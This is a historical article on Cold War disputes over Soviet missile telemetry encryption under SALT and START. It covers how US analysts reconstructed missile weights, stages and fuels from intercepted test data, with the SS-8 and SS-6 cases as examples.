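# Missile telemetry encryption disputes in SALT II and START verification

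## Missile tests, telemetry and treaty verification

Missile telemetry is the data a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, such as its acceleration, engine pressures and rate of fuel use. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union recorded each other's telemetry, and from the 1970s both used the recordings to check whether the other was complying with treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. The recordings also revealed how well the missiles worked. When the Soviet Union began to encrypt part of its test data, the two governments had to agree on how much a state may hide about a weapon it has agreed to limit. The United States and Russia were still negotiating this in 2010.

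Engineers depend on radio because they have few other ways to learn how a missile test went. Until launch, an umbilical cable connects the missile to their instruments. After that the missile flies thousands of kilometers, and little of it survives to examine. Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a once-secret article that the CIA released in 1994, describes the routine at any missile range. Sensors turn each reading into an electrical signal, a transmitter sends many such signals at once, and ground stations along the route relay them to a control center, where each appears as a line on a long strip of paper. A test missile of the period typically sent 40 to 60 streams of measurements, called channels; *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a trade press article by Robinson (1979), puts the figure at about 50. To read the lines, engineers also need a key showing which channel carries which measurement,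 and conversion factors that turn the height of a line into units of pressure, temperature or flow. Treaty negotiators later called this material interpretive data.

Anyone with a suitable receiver in the right place can record the same broadcast. The missile soon climbs into the line of sight of distant receivers. From an altitude of 200 kilometers, a transmitter has a clear path to points on the ground about 1,600 kilometers away. A listening post beyond the border usually misses the first part of the flight, while the missile is below its horizon, and then picks up the signal. Foreign analysts lacked the data needed to interpret the signal and had to reconstruct it from physics and from their knowledge of their own country's missiles.

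Telemetry encryption blocks this access by encoding the values in some or all of the channels before transmission. A listener can still record the signal, but the numbers are meaningless without the code. An American official told Robinson that the Soviet Union used a one-time code, which made the data "all but impossible" to decipher. A testing state can also lower the transmitter's power or aim the signal in a narrow beam at its own stations. Another method, encapsulation, is to broadcast nothing, record the data on board and recover the tape in a capsule. All these methods are known as telemetric denial.

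### The parts of a missile

The lower and much larger part of a long-range ballistic missile consists of one or more stages, each with its own engine and propellant, which may be liquid fuel and oxidizer in tanks or a solid charge. Each stage burns and drops away, and then the next one fires. In Brandwein's sample flight, the first stage shuts down after 100 seconds, the second burns for another 145, and small engines then trim the speed for ten more. Powered flight lasts less than four and a half minutes, and the payload coasts the rest of the way like a thrown stone.

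The payload sits on top of the missile. Its main part is the reentry vehicle, the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere to its target. Early missiles carried one reentry vehicle, but by the 1970s many carried several, along with a dispensing mechanism that changes course between releases to send each one to a different target. The treaties call these multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The payload may also include decoys and other devices to confuse missile defenses.

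SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), supplied most of the terms used in the later disputes. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is essentially a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the continental United States and the continental Soviet Union. An SLBM is a submarine-launched ballistic missile. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and the decoys. Throw-weight mattered most to military planners because it limits the number and weight of the warheads a missile can deliver.

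### Checking a treaty from outside

The Soviet-American treaties of the 1970s did not provide for inspectors. Each side relied on its own "national technical means" of verification, which were satellites, radars, ships, aircraft and listening posts operating from outside the other's territory. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 study for the US Congress, points out that both governments would have run these systems even without a treaty, because they supply basic military intelligence.

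Inspection had been an obstacle to agreement for years. In the 1960s the two governments left underground nuclear explosions out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty partly because they could not agree on how many on-site inspections were needed, according to the Congressional Research Service. A State Department summary, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, mentions "intensive research" into ways of checking an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Agreements became more common as monitoring instruments improved, and their terms depended on what those instruments could detect.

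Satellites could see launchers, because a missile silo is a large fixed structure that takes a long time to dig and a missile submarine has to come into port. The first accord on strategic offensive arms, the US-Soviet *Interim Agreement* (1972), therefore limited things that a photo interpreter could count. It stopped the construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers and capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Bennett, defending SALT II in an opinion article, wrote that satellite cameras could pick out details as small as a golf ball and that the treaty's critics generally skipped over the counting of launchers. The golf ball claim deserves some caution because it is an advocate's description of a secret camera, but the claim about critics fits the debate, which focused on other matters.

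Satellite photographs could show a missile's length and diameter, but not its weight. Analysts could estimate a good deal from these measurements, and according to The Space Review, close-up satellite pictures helped them calculate the range of Soviet missiles. But two missiles of the same size can differ in their engines, propellant and payload. SALT II made such differences legally important. It allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, and it counted a missile as a new type if it differed from those already tested by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, or if it had a different number of stages or switched between liquid and solid propellant. For a missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms, the margin was 100 kilograms, which satellite photographs could not measure.

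Warheads were also hard to count, because a missile in a closed silo looks the same from above whether it carries one reentry vehicle or ten. The negotiators therefore tied the count to test flights. Under SALT II, once a type of missile had flown with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as a MIRVed missile. A type also could not fly with more reentry vehicles than it had carried in earlier tests. The limit was ten for the Soviet RS-20, which NATO called the SS-18, and seven for the American Minuteman III, although the United States had deployed the Minuteman III with no more than three. The limit also covered simulated releases, in which the missile performed the release maneuvers without releasing anything. Observers therefore had to follow what the missile did in flight, and telemetry was a good way to do it. The Federation of American Scientists notes in its history of the treaty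 that some of the characteristics SALT II limited become apparent only during testing.

Even good data had to be evaluated. The Congressional Research Service separates monitoring, which is the collection of information, from evaluation, when political leaders later decide whether uncertain evidence amounts to a violation. Much of the dispute over encryption took place during evaluation.

### The treaties, 1972 to 2026

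SALT I, named for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, consists of two accords signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, on defenses against missiles, and the five-year Interim Agreement on offensive launchers. SALT II, signed in Vienna on June 18, 1979, limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250, and added the limits on missile improvements. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Both governments said they would observe it anyway. President Reagan abandoned that policy in 1986, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encrypted telemetry among the violations he cited. START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was signed on July 31, 1991, after nine years of negotiation.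 The Senate Intelligence Committee (1992) summarized its main limits as 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on December 5, 2009. New START entered into force on February 5, 2011 and expired in February 2026.

SALT I contains no rule on telemetry, although popular accounts sometimes credit it with a ban on encrypted test data. Article V of the Interim Agreement forbids each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification." Article XII of the ABM Treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' text, has the same wording. Neither telemetry nor encryption is mentioned in the articles of either accord, or in the protocol and statements attached to the Interim Agreement. A government could argue that encoding test data was a form of concealment, but only as an interpretation of the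 text. Theّ phrase "national technical means" was also left undefined, and Bernard (2016), in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*, a history published by the US National Security Agency, suspects that the drafters kept it vague on purpose.

Telemetry first appears by name in SALT II, which banned encryption only where it impeded verification. START I required the unencrypted broadcast of telemetry from nearly all tests and an exchange of the tapes. New START reduced this to an exchange of data on no more than five launches a year.

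### Compliance and secrets in one signal

Checking whether a missile complies with a treaty requires answers to only a few questions, mostly about weights, stages and reentry vehicles. Intelligence services want to know much more. According to Bernard, American analysts wanted to learn about Soviet missiles' fuel composition, booster reliability, type of guidance and accuracy, as well as the problems the designers were having and the pace of their program. SALT II limited almost none of this. Information that a record reveals beyond what is needed to judge compliance may be called excess disclosure.

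If the data needed to verify a treaty and the data a state wanted to keep secret were on separate telemetry channels, the state could encrypt the secret channels and leave the others open. Soviet negotiators took roughly this position. Robinson reports that they gave accuracy as an example of data they should be free to encrypt, since no treaty limit depended on it. They had a fair case on accuracy, but other measurements are harder to separate. The acceleration record, which Brandwein considers the most useful, helps an analyst work out the weight of a stage and its payload. With calibration, it also yields the engine's specific impulse, the thrust obtained from each unit of propellant flow, which is a clue to the propellants the designers chose. A state that leaves this record open so that others can check weight therefore also reveals data about its engine.

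Encoded channels look much alike to a monitoring state, and only the testing state knows what data they conceal. An official quoted by Robinson asked how the United States could be certain that encoded channels held nothing relevant. The official said that if fuel-flow data were encoded, range, launch-weight and throw-weight would become hard to determine.

The two sides could agree on a list of measurements that must stay open and keep everything else private, but an observer who asks for a particular measurement admits to being able to intercept, identify and use it. Leaving a measurement off the list can be just as revealing, because it suggests that the observer has another source. The same official claimed that the United States had a secret method of determining a missile's accuracy without telemetry, which the other side might deduce if American negotiators left accuracy measurements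 off the list.

American officials had reason to think that the Soviet Union would exploit such knowledge. A weapons expert told Robinson that Soviet engineers had been working on recoverable data capsules ever since Moscow discovered how heavily the United States depended on intercepted telemetry. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, similarly complained that Soviet officials had not known the KH-11 satellite took pictures until they obtained its manual. Both were describing Soviet thinking from the outside, and Graham was addressing a group hostile to SALT II, so their remarks are better evidence of American anxiety than of Soviet motives. Concern about revealing intelligence capabilities also affected what the White House could show the public. According to *The Key SALT Issue*, a press article from the time, officials considered releasing satellite photographs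 to build public support for the treaty, and found the idea more attractive because Moscow already knew how the satellite worked.

In November 1990, during the START negotiations, the White House's National Security Council staff asked which characteristics of Soviet telemetry broadcasts the intelligence agencies would want a treaty to specify. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, replied in *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990). It supplied some parameters but preferred a general promise that each side's practices would be "sufficient" for the other to monitor the treaty, with current practices in transmitter power and modulation as the standard. This would have required the Soviet Union to maintain those practices without telling it exactly how strong a signal the satellites needed. Censors have redacted much of the reasoning, so the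 memorandum does not prove that the office preferred this approach for reasons of secrecy. It also concerns the form of the signal, not the choice of measurements.

SALT II's negotiators wrote no list of required measurements either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the country conducting the test therefore decided what to encrypt.

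## What intercepted telemetry revealed, 1957 to 1972

When the two governments signed SALT I in 1972, American analysts had been studying Soviet missile telemetry for 16 years. They could usually tell how many stages a missile had, whether it burned liquid or solid propellant, and roughly what share of its weight was payload. Absolute weights were much harder to determine. The analysts argued for years about two important missiles, the SS-6 and the SS-8, and some of their answers were wrong.

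### Stations, aircraft and ships

American engineers knew something about Soviet telemetry before they recorded any. According to *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004), a formerly secret NSA history, German rocket engineers who returned from the Soviet Union in the early 1950s reported that Soviet teams were building on German missile designs, perhaps including the V-2's nine-channel radio system. In late 1954 a CIA officer argued, with supporting calculations, that existing sites in Turkey could pick up signals from tests at Kapustin Yar, a range in southern Russia. The Army station at Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, did so on June 20, 1956, when it recorded 16 channels from a short-range missile. A month later American engineers intercepted a 48-channel signal of a kind that Soviet ICBMs and satellites later carried. Reported intercepts rose from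 54 in 1956 to 150 in 1957 and more than 200 by August 1959.

The stations recorded the signals on magnetic tape. A typical recorder of the late 1950s ran for 15 minutes, long enough to cover the few minutes of powered flight.

Because the signals traveled in straight lines, a receiver's position determined which part of a flight it could record. The Soviet Union launched its ICBMs from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, now better known as Baikonur, and most came down thousands of kilometers to the east on the Kamchatka peninsula. The United States therefore needed receivers at both ends of the flight path.

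The United States monitored launches from stations in Turkey, Pakistan and Iran. The Air Force post at Samsun, in Turkey, concentrated on Kapustin Yar, and its post at Trabzon on Tyuratam. In 1956 the CIA picked the shah's hunting palace near Behshahr, in northern Iran, for a temporary clandestine site, which began to record tests from Tyuratam in 1959. This was unusual, according to The Space Review, because the NSA ran many of the other stations from American military bases. The CIA opened a second Iranian station in 1964, in the mountains farther east. The two eventually went by the code names TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II. An Iranian account in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024) puts them at Safi Abad, by Behshahr, and at Kabkan in Khorasan, and mentions a third base at Pars Abad.

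The second Iranian station, about 1,000 kilometers from the launch site, was closer than any other American post. A missile rose above its horizon at an altitude of roughly 85 kilometers, compared with nearly 140 at Behshahr, about 1,300 kilometers away. A receiver on a mountain can detect a missile at somewhat lower altitudes than these. Neither station could normally record the first minute after liftoff. The CIA kept both until the Iranian revolution of 1979.

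Aircraft could fill part of the gap, because a receiver at high altitude has a more distant horizon. In 1959 a U-2 spy plane flying along the Soviet-Iranian border recorded the first-stage flight of a Soviet ICBM, according to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*. The Air Force used converted EB-47 bombers for similar work, but they did not record first stages from Tyuratam. All such flights depended on warning, which often came from other listeners who had picked up Soviet communications that pointed to a coming launch.

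At the other end, the main station was on Shemya, an island in the Aleutians. An Army sergeant named Clampett assembled the first equipment there in an unused building, and on January 30, 1958, the station made the first American recording of telemetry from a Soviet ICBM as it reentered the atmosphere. From 1961, four modified Navy EA-3B aircraft with Army operators aboard flew from Shemya to collect telemetry, radar and optical data near Kamchatka. Two large range ships, the *General H.H. Arnold* and the *General Hoyt S. Vandenberg*, sailed several times a year when Bernard's colleagues expected long-range tests, some of which ended in the open Pacific. The Navy also sent four small destroyer escorts, which were less suitable. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association recalls that their rolling wore out the motors that aimed the antennas, often before the ships had reached their stations.

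The United States launched the first Rhyolite satellite in 1970. Earlier telemetry satellites had flown in low orbits and spent little time over their targets. From its much higher orbit, Rhyolite could collect signals almost continuously, even while a missile was still on the pad. It covered the launch and the middle of the flight, but the Navy veterans write that it gave poor results on reentry. The United States therefore still needed Shemya and the ships and aircraft near Kamchatka.

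### Recognizing the channels

An NSA engineer whom Bernard quotes called raw telemetry "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented." Analysts first had to establish that a signal was telemetry and match it to a particular test, then separate its channels. Early Soviet transmitters went through their sensors in turn and represented each reading by the timing of a radio pulse. Equipment on the ground sorted the pulses into separate, unlabeled traces. Some traces were flat, some jumped once when a device switched on, and others sloped or curved.

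Brandwein explains that analysts supplied the labels by starting with what any missile designer would need to measure. Every test missile would have a channel for acceleration and another for the pressure in the combustion chamber. A liquid-fueled engine with pumps would probably also have channels for turbine speed, the flow of fuel and oxidizer, and the pressure at each pump's inlet and outlet. Analysts knew what these measurements looked like on American flights and searched the Soviet recording for counterparts.

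They could test a candidate for acceleration with simple physics. While an engine burns steadily, its thrust stays constant and the missile gets lighter, so the acceleration rises along a particular curve. Call the thrust F, the starting mass m₀, the rate at which the engine burns propellant f, and the time since ignition t. Then

a = F / (m₀ − f·t)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by f gives the form that Brandwein uses:

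a × (K₁ − t) = K₂

K₁ is the starting mass divided by the flow rate, which is the number of seconds the engine would take to burn the entire vehicle if it could. K₂ is the thrust divided by the flow rate, which is the specific impulse. A trace that followed this curve was probably acceleration.

Analysts used the first trace they identified to find the one for chamber pressure. Thrust is proportional to chamber pressure, so small irregularities in the engine appear in both channels at the same moment. A trace with the same small bumps but without the rising curve was a good candidate for chamber pressure. Analysts identified some of the remaining channels by how they changed at engine shutdown. Pressures in the propellant lines fall to zero in well under a second, while the heavy turbine that drives the pumps takes four to eight seconds to spin down.

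Analysts needed only a few identifications to tell whether a test belonged to a known series or introduced a new missile. This information was politically useful in the late 1950s, when Americans argued over a "missile gap," a supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs. The Space Review reports that telemetry pointed to testing at a measured pace and a missile still under development. Satellite photographs eventually settled the debate by showing that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs.

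### From ratios to weights

Analysts could identify a channel without knowing its scale. They could see that the acceleration had doubled, for example, without knowing either value in meters per second squared. Brandwein, in *The SS-8 Controversy*, a second CIA article, compares the problem to studying a car when only the dashboard dials are visible. An engineer could tell that the car had an internal combustion engine, but would struggle to say whether the engine belonged in a Volkswagen or a Cadillac.

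Analysts could still calculate weight ratios. In the sample flight in Brandwein's earlier article, the second stage burns for 145 seconds. If an analyst extends its acceleration curve past shutdown, the curve reaches infinity 58 seconds later, when the vehicle would have no mass left if it had kept burning. The weight remaining at shutdown is therefore 58/145, or 40 percent, of the weight of the propellant burned. That remainder includes the empty stage, so it is an upper limit on the payload. An analyst can calculate this ratio without knowing the accelerometer's scale, but the ratio alone does not give a weight in kilograms.

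To calculate mass in kilograms, analysts had to work out the size of some part of the missile, usually the propellant tanks. Liquid sloshes in a tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the acceleration, provided the liquid is deep enough that the shape of the bottom doesn't matter. A slow ripple on a liquid-level channel could therefore reveal the diameter. Fuel from the upper tank passes the lower tank in a long pipe, which vibrates somewhat like an organ pipe, at a lower frequency the longer it is. The frequency of a second, faster ripple in the pump inlet pressure therefore indicated the length of the lower tank. Brandwein also describes a rough relation between an engine's thrust and the time its chamber pressure takes to fall at shutdown, which could distinguish a very large engine from a moderate one.

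By 1964 analysts had found true scales for just two instruments. One was a liquid-level sensor whose signal traced a series of humps as the tank emptied. Once analysts knew the length of one tank from another source, they could work out how far the level fell during each cycle of the sensor, and then use the same sensor to measure tanks on other missiles. The other instrument was the accelerometer. Analysts could calibrate it by reconstructing the flight on a computer or, more easily, by using a recording from before launch, when an accelerometer registers exactly one g, the pull of gravity. Such recordings were rare because they required unusual weather that bent the signal along the earth's surface to a station far beyond the horizon.

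Analysts determined the actual specific impulse from a calibrated accelerometer, and the propellant flow rate from tank size and burn time. They could then calculate the missile's starting weight and thrust.

### An illustrative throw-weight calculation

In an example with invented numbers, an upper stage burns for 150 seconds in a vacuum at constant thrust. Its calibrated accelerometer shows the acceleration due to thrust rising from 15 to 60 meters per second squared, so the mass must have fallen by a factor of 4.

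Suppose that another channel shows propellant flowing at 100 kilograms per second. The rest is arithmetic:

- Propellant burned: 100 × 150 = 15,000 kilograms.
- This is three quarters of the starting mass, so the mass at ignition was 20,000 kilograms.
- Mass at burnout: 20,000 − 15,000 = 5,000 kilograms.
- If the empty stage weighs 1,500 kilograms, the throw-weight is 5,000 − 1,500 = 3,500 kilograms.

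Analysts can also calculate the engine's specific impulse and thrust from the same readings. Fitting the acceleration curve gives K₁ = 200 seconds and K₂ = 3,000 newton-seconds per kilogram. K₂ is the specific impulse, and multiplying it by the mass flow rate gives a thrust of 300,000 newtons.

If the testing state encrypts the flow channel, the acceleration channel still shows the fourfold fall in mass, but the analyst has to estimate the propellant by other means, such as the size of the tanks. If that estimate is uncertain by 10 percent, the propellant weighs between 13,500 and 16,500 kilograms. The mass at burnout is one third of the propellant's mass, so it lies between 4,500 and 5,500 kilograms. Subtracting the empty stage leaves a throw-weight of 3,000 to 4,000 kilograms, an uncertainty of about 14 percent either way.

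The percentage grows because the error stays at 500 kilograms while the subtraction leaves a smaller number. A 10 percent error in propellant is easy to make, since a tank's volume depends on the square of its diameter and a 5 percent error in diameter is enough. SALT II's 5 percent margin for throw-weight would be 175 kilograms here. To measure throw-weight that closely, the analyst would have to know the propellant weight to within 3.5 percent, even with a perfect figure for the empty stage. Comparing two versions of one missile could be easier, since some of the same errors would affect both estimates.

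Encrypting the flow channel therefore makes the answer less precise but does not prevent the analyst from reaching one. The example also overstates the value of the unencrypted channel, because it assumes that the analyst can convert the trace into kilograms per second. American analysts had not calibrated flow meters by 1964. They worked in the opposite direction, calculating the flow from the size of the tanks.

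Other sensors could replace some telemetry channels better than others. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korea's Teapodong-2 Unha Missile Launch* explains that radar can track a rocket closely enough to determine its acceleration, and from that its specific impulse and thrust-to-weight ratio. Radar cannot determine the rocket's weight during powered flight, but it can help estimate a reentry vehicle's weight later, because how the vehicle slows in the atmosphere depends partly on its weight. Telemetry could provide fuel flow directly. By this reasoning, a state that encrypted acceleration but left fuel flow unencrypted would deprive a well-equipped observer of less information than one that did the reverse.

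### Which channels bear on a treaty

The table below sorts typical measurements by their use in checking limits like those in SALT II and by their other military value. Most of the measurements appear in the lists by Brandwein and Bernard.

| Channel | Use for treaty limits | Other military value |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Number of stages; ratio of payload to propellant | Engine efficiency; precision of engine shutdown |
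| Combustion chamber pressure | Rough size of the engine; check on the number of stages | Engine design; steadiness of burning |
| Propellant flow | Launch-weight and throw-weight | Engine efficiency; propellant mixture |
| Liquid level in the tanks | Tank size, and from it weight | Choice of propellants; fuel wasted at shutdown |
| Pump inlet pressure | Length of the lower tank | Design of pumps and feed lines |
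| Pump outlet pressure, gas generator pressure, turbine speed | Liquid or solid propellant | Engine design and reliability |
| Deceleration of the reentry vehicle | Weight of the reentry vehicle | Its shape and behavior in the atmosphere, which affect accuracy |
| Angles of engines and control surfaces | Little | Steering and stability |
| Autopilot position, temperature and vibration | Little, if the missile carries one reentry vehicle | Guidance, accuracy and reliability |
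| Engine vibration and nozzle wear | Little | Reliability and engine design |

Seven of the ten rows serve both purposes, and none serves the treaty alone. The count depends on how one groups the channels, and a different missile would have a different list. But the overlap follows from the physics, because a missile's weight and its engine's performance appear in the same equation.

The data in the last three rows are the best candidates for encryption, and they include much of the data on accuracy, which Soviet negotiators later wanted to keep private. But on a missile with several reentry vehicles, the autopilot data could also show the maneuvers that release them, and SALT II limited the number of reentry vehicles. Encrypting one channel can also make the open ones harder to interpret, since analysts identified chamber pressure by comparing it with acceleration. Brandwein describes telemetry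 analysis as cumulative, with each success leading to the next and each error spreading in the same way.

### The SS-8: a missile of two sizes

The largest American disputes over missile telemetry in these years did not involve Soviet encryption. On April 9, 1961, the Soviet Union began testing an ICBM that matched neither the SS-6, its huge first model, nor the SS-7, a smaller one that had first flown in February. American analysts called the new missile the SS-8 and, according to Brandwein, argued about its size for more than two years.

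One group, supported mainly by the Air Force, reasoned from what the Soviet Union seemed to need. The Soviet Union already had a small new missile, so the other new missile was presumably very large and built to carry an enormous bomb. Soviet leaders were boasting of such weapons. Air Force contractors then used optical data and telemetry from one reentry to calculate that the nose cone weighed about 11 tonnes. Critics replied that the calculation assumed a simple cone with a rounded tip, and that a different shape would invalidate the result.

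The evidence for a small missile came largely from the engine channels. Second-stage telemetry resembled that of a space rocket stage whose thrust analysts put at about 65,000 pounds, far too little for an 11-tonne nose cone. Chamber pressure in the SS-8's second stage also fell to zero in 0.16 to 0.18 seconds at shutdown, which on a graph of known engines corresponded to a thrust of 45,000 to 100,000 pounds. Those who argued that the missile was large replied that no law of physics tied shutdown time to thrust. As proof, they produced test records of a large American engine that had shut down in a fraction of its normal time after engineers fitted a different valve.

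In early 1963 the official estimate was that the SS-8 was either a small missile weighing about 73 tonnes, with a warhead of 1.6 tonnes, or a large one weighing about 300 tonnes, with a warhead of nearly 8 tonnes. Three panels studied the question that year. The first debated for three days without reaching a conclusion. The second, six scientists under Marvin Stern, heard evidence for a week and concluded that the second-stage engine was probably small, and the third agreed. A new estimate in October described the missile as small, but the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency dissented in a footnote. The Soviet Union displayed the missile at a parade in November 1964, and its reentry vehicle evidently weighed between 1.4 and 1.8 tonnes.

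Brandwein concludes that analysts should follow the data and distrust theories about what the other side must need. The outcome supports him, since the majority had reached the right answer a year before the parade. However, the Stern panel also looked at the SS-7 and found the data on it hardly better than the data on the SS-8. Nobody had argued about the SS-7 because everyone had expected a small missile, so agreement among analysts was weak evidence that the telemetry was clear. Smith notes in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that the 1959 national estimate on Soviet missiles contained no disagreements, while the October 1964 estimate contained several. He attributes the change mainly to the larger amount of data, which gave analysts more to interpret differently.

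### The SS-6: good data, wrong fuel

The SS-6, which its designers called the R-7, was a stricter test of the method. It launched Sputnik in 1957, and its frequent space launches gave the United States plentiful telemetry for a decade. In 1967 the Soviet Union exhibited one at the Paris Air Show, so American specialists could finally compare their reconstruction with the actual rocket. Wonus's *The Case of the SS-6* calls the reconstruction "disappointingly wide of the mark."

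The error about the fuel began with telemetry from liquid-level sensors in the central stage's two tanks, which showed both levels falling at about the same rate. American analysts assumed that the tanks had the same diameter, as they would expect in an American rocket. Brandwein's 1964 guide to telemetry called this a "reasonable assumption." Equal rates would then mean a 1:1 mixture by volume, so the analysts inferred that the rocket burned an amine-based fuel with liquid oxygen. In Paris they saw that the lower tank was noticeably narrower than the upper one. The true mixture was about 1.60:1, which fits kerosene and liquid oxygen, as Soviet announcements had suggested. For cylindrical tanks, these figures imply that the upper tank was only about a quarter wider than the lower one.

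Analysts made other mistakes because they trusted American practice over the recorded evidence. Telemetry indicated that the first stage and the central stage used a common engine, but they scaled the first stage's performance according to American design rules and so got its specific impulse, thrust and weight wrong. They also failed to realize that each engine had several combustion chambers, partly because they lacked data. Soviet engineers usually monitored the separate chambers only on the earliest flights of a new missile, and the United States had not intercepted powered-flight telemetry from those flights.

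Wonus blames poor judgment for nearly all of this and considers the data adequate. He also says the analysts were right about the number of engines, the liquid oxygen, the arrangement of the plumbing and, most important, the weight the rocket could carry. A recording from the launch pad had given them a reliable scale for the accelerometer on the central stage, so they knew that stage's performance well enough to work out the payload despite their mistakes about the fuel and the first stage.

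## SALT I and the first encrypted tests, 1972 to 1977

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to encode some of the telemetry that American analysts had been recording since 1956, and the United States had to decide whether SALT I allowed this.

### What the 1972 agreements prohibited

Both SALT I accords forbade interference with national technical means and deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but neither mentioned telemetry. Encoding a radio signal does not stop anyone from receiving it, so the rule against interference hardly applied. A complaint had to rest on the rule against concealment. That rule covered only measures that impeded verification of "compliance with the provisions" of the agreement, so a state was free to hide anything the agreement did not limit.

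The Interim Agreement limited very little about the missiles themselves. It froze the number of launchers and allowed silos to grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The United States had also wanted to limit missile volume. When Soviet negotiators refused, it declared unilaterally that it would treat any missile much larger than the biggest existing "light" missile as "heavy", a class the agreement restricted. The biggest light missile was the Soviet SS-11, at 69 cubic meters. In April 1973 the Soviet Union began testing its replacement, the SS-19, at about 100 cubic meters, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a study by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank critical of the agreements. Because the SS-19 fitted into permitted silos and the American declaration did not bind the Soviet Union, even perfect telemetry on the missile's size and weight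 would not have proved a violation.

The State Department applied this reasoning to encryption in a July 1979 report, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The department wrote that encoding test data would have been inconsistent with the Interim Agreement if it had impeded verification, but that "it has not been considered to have done so." The department was defending SALT II at the time, so it had an interest in showing that the Soviets had complied with SALT I. Still, its reading fits the agreement's wording, and critics of Soviet conduct had trouble naming a SALT I limit that encoded telemetry made impossible to check.

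The rule against concealment also did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices." The Soviet Union relied on this exemption to defend the covers over its submarine yards, which it described as a standard practice much older than SALT I. The exemption does not mention flight testing, so it offered little protection for encoded telemetry, whenever the encoding began.

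### The Air Force plan of 1972

The first argument over encryption and SALT I concerned American missiles. In July 1972, two months after the signing in Moscow, Brandwein heard from a colleague that the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Organization planned to encrypt telemetry from all American missile tests by 1974. He wrote to ask whether this was true and which directive had ordered it, because he was concerned that the encryption might violate the ABM Treaty's rule against concealment.

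The reply appears to confirm a somewhat narrower plan, under an Air Force regulation, to encrypt telemetry that became classified once ground stations received it. The plan would have closed an obvious security gap, since classifying a measurement does little good if the missile has already broadcast it to anyone listening.

David Brandwein forwarded both messages to Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology (Brandwein, 1972, *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*). He wrote that he was "really worried about this" and that something should be done to make the Air Force change its plans. He suggested that Duckett contact John Foster, the Pentagon research chief who had initiated the order. Duckett could also take the matter to the Verification Panel, the White House committee on SALT monitoring, or have a colleague raise it in the intelligence agencies' SALT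 monitoring group.

The legal case against the plan was weak. The ABM Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and Soviet analysts would have learned little from an American offensive missile's telemetry about whether the United States was complying with the treaty. But Brandwein had spent years working with Soviet telemetry, and if the United States encrypted its own, it would have been awkward for it to object if the Soviet Union did the same. That concern would explain his alarm better than the treaty article does, though he did not raise it in the note.

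He wrote the note before anyone had settled the matter, so it does not establish that the Air Force ever encrypted a test. Later Soviet complaints provide a faint clue. The State Department's 1979 report lists the questions Soviet officials had raised about American compliance, which concerned shelters over missile silos, old Atlas and Titan launchers, a half-built radar site in Montana, the radar on Shemya, other large American radars, and leaks to the press. Telemetry is not on the list. Perhaps the Air Force had dropped its plan or applied it to only a few channels. But Soviet officials might also have kept quiet about American encryption because their own side was encrypting, or because a complaint would have revealed what their receivers could pick up.

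The Soviet Union also needed telemetry less than the United States did. Sidney Graybeal, who represented the United States on the Standing Consultative Commission from 1973 to 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that technical monitoring mattered much more for watching a closed society than an open one. He said a Soviet official could find out what had become of an old American missile silo by reading the county records or driving there to look. If both sides had encrypted everything, the United States would probably have lost more information than the Soviet Union.

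### American silo shelters

The silo shelters are the best-documented American practice that the Soviet Union called deliberate concealment. From 1973, crews modernizing Minuteman silos worked under prefabricated covers of about 2,700 square feet, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. Between four and twelve were in place at any given time, each for ten days to four weeks. Graybeal considered the shelters the only legitimate grounds for Soviet complaint. The United States said they kept the weather out. It cut their size by almost half in 1977, which did not satisfy the Soviet side, and stopped using them in May 1979.

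The Americans defended the shelters by their purpose, while the Soviet Union objected to their effect on its satellites. The two governments reversed these positions over telemetry. Soviet negotiators argued that they were hiding data unrelated to any treaty limit, and American officials worried about what the encoding kept them from seeing, whatever the reason for it. The 1972 wording supported both arguments because it prohibited concealment only if it was deliberate and impeded verification.

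### The first encoded Soviet tests

The Soviet Union had encoded some telemetry channels since the mid-1970s, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The early charges involved the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. The Heritage Foundation based its account on a December 1977 *Reader's Digest* article by Melvin Laird, who was secretary of defense when the two sides signed SALT I. According to the Foundation's account, the Soviet Union encrypted data from SS-20 tests, and the United States later decoded it. The data led analysts to believe that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast.

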